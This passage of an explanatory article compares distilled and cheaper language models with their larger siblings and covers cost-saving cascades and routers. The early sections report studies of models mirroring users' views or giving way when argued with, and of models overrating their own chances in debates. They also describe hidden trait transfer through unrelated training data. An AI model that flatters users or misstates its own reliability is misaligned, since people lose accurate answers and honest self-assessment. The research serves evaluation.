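| Sabiá-4 / Sabiazinho-4 | 60.5% / 50.0% | 92.1% / 78.9% |

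When the user argued, no small model mirrored the user more often than its larger sibling. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on only 3 of the 38 topics, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6 and a median of 30 across all the models. The GPT and Sabiá pairs each differ by four or five topics, which may be noise because there was only one conversation for each topic and user type. But when the user asked for an opinion, Gemini 3.1 Flash mirrored the user almost three times as often as Pro.

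Haiku's result shows that a cheap model doesn't have to give in to the user in an argument. Nogueira and colleagues attribute such resistance to training. But on 8 topics, Haiku argued against both the user who supported the position and the user who opposed it. Its answers on those topics still depended on the user's view, but they moved away from it instead of toward it. Haiku took a consistent position on about 60% of topics, slightly more than Opus did.

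These results are compatible with the flip rates, because most of the 38 topics have no right answer, and conceding a point in a debate about pensions may be sensible. The result on Qwen, Llama and GPT models, where the cheaper member of a family was less stable, is more relevant to factual tasks. Haiku 4.5 could still give up right answers on factual questions.

### Overrating its own case

A model can also misjudge how well it is arguing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions, pairing different models from a set of ten. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained the bet.

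Only one side can win a debate, so two well-calibrated debaters' estimates of their own chances should add up to about 100%. The models' bets on themselves averaged 72.9% at the start and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with bets above 75%. The researchers cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, so some overconfidence is normal among people too.

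DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model, had the highest average opening bet at 79.1%, just ahead of QwQ-32B at 78.8%. Its average comes from only 11 debates and has a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. That range includes the overall mean and the averages of five other models.

#### Whether its confidence was justified

High bets aren't overconfident if the model usually wins. Prasad and Nguyen don't publish a win rate for each model, so readers can't check the 79% against results. Six AI judges decided each debate, but they were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7%. The researchers considered these verdicts too unreliable to use for their main findings.

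The distilled model opposed the motion in 5 of its 11 debates. An average debater with the same mix of sides would have won about 48% of the time under these judges, so that mix gives no reason to expect a win rate near 79%. The model could still have been a better debater than its opponents.

Debates between two copies of the same model avoid the problem, because exactly one copy wins and the average chance of winning must be 50%. The models were told that they faced an equally capable copy. The distilled model's opening bets averaged 76.7%, about 27 points too high, with a margin of about 8. This was again the highest average of the ten models, which together averaged 64.1%. These bets are better evidence of overconfidence than its bets against other models, although there were only 12 of them, on six motions.

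The distilled model bet 55.8% on average at the start, even when the instructions stated that its chance was exactly 50%. Most of the excess over 50% disappeared once the prompt contained the answer.

#### What the bets measure

A bet is not quite the same as a stated probability. Under the study's betting rules, the winner receives both bets and the loser loses its own. If $b$ is a model's bet, $b'$ its opponent's and $p$ its chance of winning, the expected gain is

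$$p\,b' - (1-p)\,b$$

This is highest when $b$ is zero, whatever the value of $p$. If the winner also gains the amount of its own bet, the best strategy is to bet 100 whenever $p$ is above 50%. Neither rule rewards a model for betting an amount that matches its true chance of winning.

In one published example, a model bet the maximum because it expected its copy to bet high too. But such strategic bets seem to have been rare in the debates between different models. Another model compared each bet with the debater's private reasoning and judged them consistent in 94.4% of cases.

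#### Is distillation the cause?

The debates don't show that distillation caused the high bets, because they included neither R1, the teacher, nor the Qwen model from which the student started. QwQ-32B and o3-mini, two other reasoning models, made opening bets almost as high. Prasad and Nguyen found no relationship between overconfidence and a model's scale, benchmark scores or status as a reasoning model.

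Gemma-3-27B, another distilled model in the debates, opened at 67.5% against other models, which was below average, but then raised its bets by 20.8 points, the largest increase of the ten models. The 14B model's bets rose by only 7.3 points against other models and hardly changed when it debated itself. If distillation had a strong and uniform effect on this kind of confidence, the two models should have had more similar results.

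Prompting models to consider why their opponent could win reduced the growth in their confidence during debates between copies of the same model. The average bet rose by 3.1 points instead of 11.1. The distilled model's opening bet was still 81.3%, so the instruction may do little for a model that is too confident from the start.

A high bet also doesn't mean that a model will refuse to change its answer. The researchers assigned each debater a side, and the debater bet on whether it would win, not whether that side was right. A student could overrate its arguments in a debate but still abandon a right answer as soon as a user challenges it, so a tester has to measure both tendencies.

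### Does a teacher's way of arguing pass to its student?

A student trained only on single questions and answers might adopt its teacher's opinions but keep more of its base model's habits when someone disagrees. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested it with a teacher, its student and a fine-tuning control.

The closest evidence is about other traits. For example, Gani and colleagues found hesitant wording in models trained on R1's reasoning, which is different from giving way in an argument.

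Traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned a student on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect, so fine-tuning on numbers alone didn't cause the change.

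The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Hidden transfer is therefore unlikely in the R1-Distill models, whose Qwen and Llama bases differ from R1's. It is more relevant to developers who train both teacher and student from the same base. In either case, a student can learn opinions from text that openly expresses them. The experiment measured preferences and other traits, but not how a student argues or whether it accepts corrections.

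Comparing commercial models from the same family also doesn't show whether a student model inherited its way of arguing from its teacher. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash mirrored the user equally often in arguments, while Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 differed by 29 points. Models in a family may behave alike because they share training data and human feedback, and a difference could come from later training that changed what the student had inherited.

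#### A direct test

A team that trains its own student can test what the student inherited from its teacher by using the four models from the earlier comparison: the teacher, the distilled student, the untouched student and the fine-tuning control. For opinions, the team can count the topics on which each of the other three models agrees with the teacher. If the distilled student agreed on 28 of 38 topics, the control on 24 and the untouched student on 23, the teacher's answers would account for at most 4 topics, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

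To test how models respond to objections, researchers should have one strong model write the arguments for both right and wrong options, in the same style and at the same length. Otherwise a distilled model might learn to recognize the sound arguments by their polish. Each model tested should face objections to both its right and wrong answers, along with a control that repeats the question. Separate versions of the test can present the argument as coming from the user, another model or the model itself.

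The team should also raise objections to the teacher's and student's answers on the same questions. It can then compare the models' flip rates on questions both got right (410 in the earlier example) and their correction rates on questions both got wrong (50 in that example).

Fifty shared mistakes are too few to measure correction well. If a model corrects 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 370 mistakes. The test therefore needs many questions that are hard for both models, and an ordinary accuracy test may not include enough of them.

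If the student gives in to objections too often, the team can add conversations with objections to the student's training data. These examples should show the teacher responding to both sound and unsound objections. Training only on unsound ones could produce a student like model F, just as Rath's training examples taught a model to choose "unknown" even when a question had an answer.

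## Using a distilled model in a cheaper pipeline

Once a company has tested a cheap model, it can use the model in three ways. The simplest is to give it all the work. Another is to add a router, a program that reads each question and chooses between the cheap model and a stronger one before either answers. The third is a cascade, in which the cheap model answers first. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it passes the question to the stronger model, which is called deferral.

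Using the cheap model alone makes sense when a paired comparison on the company's own questions shows an acceptable loss of accuracy. This option costs the least and has no threshold to maintain. It suits long tasks less well, because small error rates compound from step to step. A router and a cascade both save the strong model for questions that need it, but only a cascade can consider how the cheap model handled the question.

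### Current prices

The possible savings depend on the price difference. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI charges the same standard rates for GPT-6 Luna. The other prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Multiple of the cheapest |
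|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 80 |

Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs 16 times as much as Haiku instead of 80 times. Luna's price for long prompts is lower, at $0.20 and $0.75.

List prices also don't show how many tokens a model will use. The programmer Simon Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at the highest. Users can't switch off Haiku 5.5's reasoning, and Willison found that the model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did. The costs in the formulas below should therefore be measured averages per answer, not list prices.

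### The cost and accuracy of a cascade

A cascade pays for the cheap model on every question and for the strong one only on deferred questions. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their costs per answer and $r$ is the share of questions deferred, the average cost per question is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

The accuracy of the cascade is

$$A = (1-r)\,a_{\text{kept}} + r\,a_{\text{deferred}}$$

where $a_{\text{kept}}$ is the cheap model's accuracy on the questions it keeps and $a_{\text{deferred}}$ is the strong model's accuracy on the rest.

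Suppose the cheap model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the strong model answers 920 correctly. An answer costs 1 unit from the cheap model and 20 from the strong one, the same ratio as between Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol. If the cascade defers 250 questions to the strong model, it costs an average of $1 + 0.25 \times 20 = 6$ units per question, regardless of which questions it defers.

The pipeline's accuracy depends on which questions it defers to the strong model. If it defers 250 of 1,000 questions at random, the cheap model gets 600 of the other 750 right and the strong model gets 230 of the 250, for a total of 83%. If the confidence score is good enough that the 250 deferred questions include 150 of the cheap model's 200 errors, the cheap model gets 700 of the 750 it keeps right. If the strong model solves 190 of the deferred questions, the total is 89%.

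| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 80% | 1 |
| Cascade, random deferral | 83% | 6 |
| Cascade, useful confidence score | 89% | 6 |
| The same, with five cheap answers per question | 89% | 10 |
| Strong model alone | 92% | 20 |

The strong model solves only 76% of the deferred questions, compared with its usual 92%, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Using 92% to forecast the cascade's accuracy would give 93%, higher than the strong model alone.

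In the fourth row, the confidence score requires five sampled answers from the cheap model, which raises the cost by two-thirds, from 6 to 10 units. If the strong model costs 80 times as much as the cheap one, the same change raises the cost only from 21 to 25 units.

A router doesn't run the cheap model on questions it sends to the strong one, so it would cost $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 20 = 5.75$ units, plus the cost of the router itself. The saving is small at these prices. The larger benefit is speed, because the strong model can start without waiting for the cheap model's answer.

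The totals don't show which deferrals helped. The answers in the example could line up like this:

| | Both right | Only strong right | Only cheap right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept (750)** | 685 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| **Deferred (250)** | 95 | 95 | 5 | 55 |

Only 95 of the 250 deferrals fix a mistake. Another 150 don't affect accuracy, because both models are right or both are wrong, and 5 replace a right answer with a wrong one. A perfect cascade would defer just the 140 questions that only the strong model gets right. It would reach 94% accuracy at a cost of 3.8 units.

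### A cascade for marking student work

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on 1,200 conversations from the education platform Khan Academy, in which a chatbot asked a high-school student to explain the reasoning behind a maths answer. A model made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had met a given criterion. The majority vote of three experts determined the correct decision in each case.

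The study paired a small model with a large one from each of three companies. The small model gave a confidence score in the same response as its judgement, so the score required no extra calls.

In 75% of cases the right judgement was "not met", so a marker who always gave that answer would be 75% accurate. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

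Kappa is 0 for the marker who always answers "not met" and 1 for perfect agreement with the experts. For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for Gemini, so he used the one with the highest kappa.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4-nano / GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite / Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
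| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Share deferred | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Saving compared with the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

In Burleigh's study, the Claude cascade cost 76% less than Opus and scored 0.017 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.005 higher to 0.039 lower. Burleigh concludes that the cascade matched Opus, but the study showed only that the loss wasn't statistically significant. Haiku alone scored 0.036 below Opus, so the data can't rule out that the cascade lost Opus's entire advantage over Haiku. Haiku alone would have saved 83%, which makes it a serious alternative for this job.

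The GPT cascade improved much more on its small model, but it deferred almost half of the decisions. Burleigh attributes the high deferral rate partly to GPT-5.4-nano's tendency to understate its confidence. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because he fitted the threshold to each model's own scores, so uniformly low scores would only have lowered the threshold. Nano's confidence was also worse than Haiku's at separating right from wrong judgements, and nano was further behind its larger model in accuracy.

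Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence averaged above 0.99 and took only three different values, so the cascade had almost no way to choose which decisions to defer. Even at the highest threshold tested, 0.99, it deferred only 13% of them. Those decisions were harder, with a kappa of 0.25 for Flash-Lite compared with 0.83 on the ones it kept, and deferring them helped. But Flash-Lite's remaining mistakes had almost the same confidence as its correct answers. The Gemini cascade was the only one with a statistically significant loss.

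Burleigh set the thresholds on the same decisions he used to evaluate them. When he set them on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, kappa changed by less than 0.005, so reusing the data had little effect. A bigger limitation is that all the decisions came from four maths problems with clear marking criteria. On the 213 decisions where the experts disagreed with each other, the AUROC of Haiku's confidence was only 0.62.

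### A threshold with a guarantee

A confidence threshold that worked on past questions may do worse on new ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment that set a limit on that risk for a distilled model. Versions of Qwen3-8B answered 4,828 maths questions and deferred to the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash when their stated confidence was low.

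The guarantee covers one kind of failure: the cheap model answers a question wrongly instead of passing it to the strong model, which would have got it right. In the worked example, this happens on 45 of 1,000 questions, or 4.5%. A cascade's accuracy can fall below the strong model's by at most this rate.

Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it. For each of 102 possible thresholds, they counted the failures $m$ among the $n$ questions in the first half. They then calculated an upper limit $p$ for the true failure rate by solving

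$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \frac{0.05}{102}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer failures if the true rate is $p$. Dividing 5% by the number of thresholds ensures there is at most a 5% chance that any of the 102 limits is too low. The final threshold is the lowest one whose limit is within the chosen tolerance, because a lower threshold defers fewer questions.

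This is a strict test. With 2,414 questions and a tolerance of 1%, a threshold passes only if it produces no more than 9 failures, an observed rate of about 0.4%. Even with no failures, establishing a 1% limit would take 759 questions, and a 2% limit would take 378.

The researchers tested four reinforcement-learning methods that reward accurate confidence, each with and without a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT. Before reinforcement learning, CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values instead of a few high ones. The table gives results without and with CalibSFT, averaged over ten random splits of the questions.

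| Training method | Deferred, 1% tolerance | Deferred, 2% tolerance | Strong-model tokens saved, 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% / 60.3% | 45.9% / 39.2% | 23.3% / 36.1% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% / 55.3% | 43.1% / 36.3% | 27.1% / 42.1% |
| CoCA | 98.7% / 71.7% | 98.7% / 51.2% | 0.6% / 33.1% |
| DCPO | 82.9% / 77.4% | 82.9% / 33.3% | 5.6% / 43.5% |

With CalibSFT, the cascades answered 82.4% to 82.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as Qwen3.7-Flash on its own (82.6%). Without it, they were equally or slightly more accurate but deferred more. For CoCA and DCPO without CalibSFT, loosening the tolerance from 1% to 2% made no difference, probably because so many answers shared the same few confidence values that no threshold fell between the two tolerances.

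The last column also shows that deferred questions took more tokens than average. DCPO with CalibSFT deferred 33.3% of the questions but used 56.5% of the tokens that Qwen3.7-Flash would have used on all of them, or about 1.7 times the average per deferred question. If the same were true in the worked example, each deferral would cost 34 units instead of 20, and the cascade would cost 9.5 units per question instead of 6. The $c_2$ in the cost formula should therefore be the strong model's average cost on deferred questions, not on all questions.

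The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. It also doesn't cover questions that both models get wrong, and Qwen3.7-Flash got 17% of questions wrong on its own.

In a related test with no second model, the researchers set a maximum error rate for the answers the model kept. The limit was 20% on eight benchmarks unlike the model's training data. None of the five training methods could certify any answers without CalibSFT, but with it they certified 17% to 23% of the questions. A cascade with such a limit would have to defer most unfamiliar work, so much of the saving would disappear.

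### Does confidence add anything to the question itself?

Like some of the probes described earlier, a deferral score may measure only how hard a question is. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) nearly reported such a score as a success in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, an October study from Cisco.

In one study, a small model answered each question ten times, and researchers measured how much its answers disagreed in meaning. On a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems, this disagreement predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations in the problem worked about as well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83, and requires only a simple text search instead of ten answers per question.

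The same score passed the test on GSM8K's school maths problems, where the small model was Gemma 3 1B, which counts as distilled, and the large one was Gemma 3 12B. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.65 for a difficulty rating based on the number of calculation steps in the official solution. A real router couldn't use that rating, because it wouldn't have the solution. A second sample of 150 problems gave almost the same result.

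A company can run an equivalent test with a classifier that sees only the question. If the classifier predicts mistakes as well as the confidence score does, a router is the better choice.

#### Other ways to overrate a deferral score

Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that deferring to the large model will help. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.87 for predicting errors and 0.73 for predicting useful deferrals. The small model's uncertainty is the same whether or not the large model can solve the problem, so it doesn't separate useful deferrals from wasted ones very well.

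Deferring a question to a larger model is sometimes the wrong fix. In a pilot on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the larger Gemma model answered only 28% correctly. Most of the questions needed a search tool instead.

Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend checking how much accuracy a perfect cascade could gain over the strong model alone. This gain equals the share of questions that only the cheap model gets right, and it was 2.1 percentage points on the arithmetic problems and 8.8 on GSM8K. When the possible gain is small, a cascade can't be much more accurate than the strong model, but it may still be worth using to save money.

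Finally, sampling can cost more than it saves. If the confidence score needs $k$ cheap answers and a strong answer costs $\gamma$ times as much as a cheap one, the cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone only when

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples per question and 56% of questions deferred, a cascade saves money only if the large model costs at least 23 times as much as the small one. Judging by their size, the larger of the two Gemma models costs only about 12 times as much. The cascade was more accurate than the large model alone (52.8% compared with 48.4%) but cost 39% more. Using five samples gave almost the same AUROC and brought the cost slightly below the large model's. Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as Haiku 5.5, so a cascade of those two would save about 31% even with ten samples, at the same deferral rate.

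#### Choosing a model before it answers

To avoid the cost of sampling, Pishehvar and colleagues also built a simple router. They stored 150 questions with a record of which model had answered each one correctly. For a new question, the router finds the most similar stored questions and uses their records to predict which model will answer correctly.

On GSM8K, the router predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.61, but it cost about 7 units per question, compared with 12 for the large model and 16.7 for the ten-sample cascade. Building the record costs as much as answering 275 questions with the large model, so the router's savings cover that cost after several hundred questions.

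The router predicted the large model's success well on the arithmetic problems, with an AUROC of 0.91, but no better than chance on GSM8K's word problems, where the AUROC was 0.52. The researchers had expected this, because arithmetic problems that look alike are about equally hard, while word problems that look alike may not be. They had checked beforehand how well a question's difficulty could be predicted from the difficulty of similar questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 for arithmetic and 0.23 for GSM8K. This check requires no new answers from either model, so it is worth doing before building a router of this kind.

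### More than two models

A company might consider a cascade of three or more models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, May 2026) tested this with eight models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of deferral score. For each budget, the study used half of the questions to find the best combination of models and thresholds, and the other half to test it.

Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting was part of the problem, because the longer cascades looked better on the questions used to choose them.

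Bouchard also derived a formula that explains when deferral works. For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the gain over random deferral, averaged over all possible deferral rates, is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

$\text{AUROC}_1$ measures how well the cheap model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. $\text{AUROC}_2$ measures how well that same confidence predicts which questions the *strong* model gets right. A higher $\text{AUROC}_2$ makes the cascade worse, because more of the questions passed to the strong model are ones it also gets wrong.

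With accuracies of 80% and 92% and an $\text{AUROC}_1$ of 0.85, the average gain is 4.9 points if $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.60 and 2.7 points if it is 0.90. In simulations with very good scores, Bouchard found that a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even though the scores predicted each model's own mistakes just as well.

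When a student and its teacher make the same mistakes on the same questions, passing those questions to the teacher would cost money without correcting the answers. A strong model from another developer could therefore be a better second stage than an equally accurate teacher. None of these studies tested a cascade from a student to its own teacher, so a company would need to compare both options on its own questions.

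### Comparing the confidence of two models

When a cascade uses a threshold on one model's confidence, only the ranking of that model's answers by confidence affects how well it can choose which questions to defer. Temperature scaling leaves that ranking unchanged, so it would move the best threshold without changing which questions the cascade defers. Calibration matters when a rule compares one model's confidence with another's, because a confidence of 0.8 has to represent the same chance of being correct for both.

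Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. They first adjust both models' confidence to fit their accuracy on labelled questions. They then group those questions by the cheap model's confidence and calculate the strong model's average advantage in each group. For a new question, only the cheap model runs at first, and its confidence determines the question's group. If the strong model has a large advantage in that group, the cascade passes the question to it.

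Suppose the cheap model's confidence is 0.45 in one group of questions and 0.30 in another, while the strong model's is 0.85 and 0.35. An ordinary threshold would defer the second group first, although neither model is likely to answer those questions correctly. The advantage rule would defer the first group first, because the strong model leads by 0.40 there and by only 0.05 in the second. But if the strong model were overconfident and gave 0.95 for both groups, its apparent advantages would be 0.50 and 0.65, and the rule would wrongly defer the second group first.

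Calibration reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the calibration error on new questions from 0.18 to 0.09. Differences in confidence smaller than the remaining 0.09 are a weak basis for deferral. A team with plenty of labelled answers from both models can compare the models' measured accuracy in each group instead of using the strong model's confidence.

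Calibrated confidence also lets a company weigh the cost of a call against the cost of a mistake. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' chances of being right and a wrong answer costs $V$, deferral is worthwhile when

$$(p_2 - p_1)\,V > c_2$$

Answering a question with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 3.6 cents with Fable 5.2. If a mistake costs $2, sending the question to Fable is worth the price when Fable is at least 1.8 percentage points more likely to be right than the distilled model. If a mistake costs 10 cents, Fable has to be at least 36 points more likely to be right. At late-2026 prices, a cascade makes the most sense for large volumes of work in which each mistake costs little.

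### Setting up a cascade

1. Draw a random sample of real work and have people determine the right answers. Run both models on every question, and record their answers, the cheap model's confidence, and the tokens and time each model used. About 2,000 independent questions would leave 1,000 for setting the threshold and 1,000 for testing it.

2. Count how often both models are right, only one is right, or neither is. If the strong model rarely fixes the cheap one's mistakes, stop here and use one model or add a search tool. Check that the confidence score takes enough different values to offer a choice of thresholds, and that it predicts mistakes better than a classifier that sees only the question.

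3. Decide how much accuracy the company is willing to lose, then set the threshold using half of the sample. Comparing a few thresholds instead of a hundred makes a guarantee easier to obtain. With five, the minimum for a 1% limit falls from 759 questions to 459.

4. Test the chosen threshold once on the other half. Report the cascade's accuracy, cost and deferral rate next to those of the cheap model alone, the strong model alone, and random deferral at the same rate. Adjusting the threshold after seeing these results would turn the test set into a second training set.

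5. Audit the answers that the cheap model keeps. Nobody gives these a second look, so confident mistakes can go unnoticed for months. If people check 300 of them at random and find 20 errors, the error rate is 6.7%, with a margin of about 2.8 points. The log should also record which model answered each deferred question. Fable 5.2's safeguards redirect many biology and cybersecurity questions to Opus models, whose accuracy the team may not have tested.

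6. Repeat the test after any change to either model, the prompt, the effort setting or the type of work. Pishehvar and colleagues didn't test whether a router still works after one of its models changes, and a new version may use confidence numbers differently. The threshold of 0.77 that Burleigh chose for Haiku 4.5, for example, could defer far too much or almost nothing with Haiku 5.5. A price change is easier to handle, because the team can recalculate the best threshold from the answers it has already labelled.
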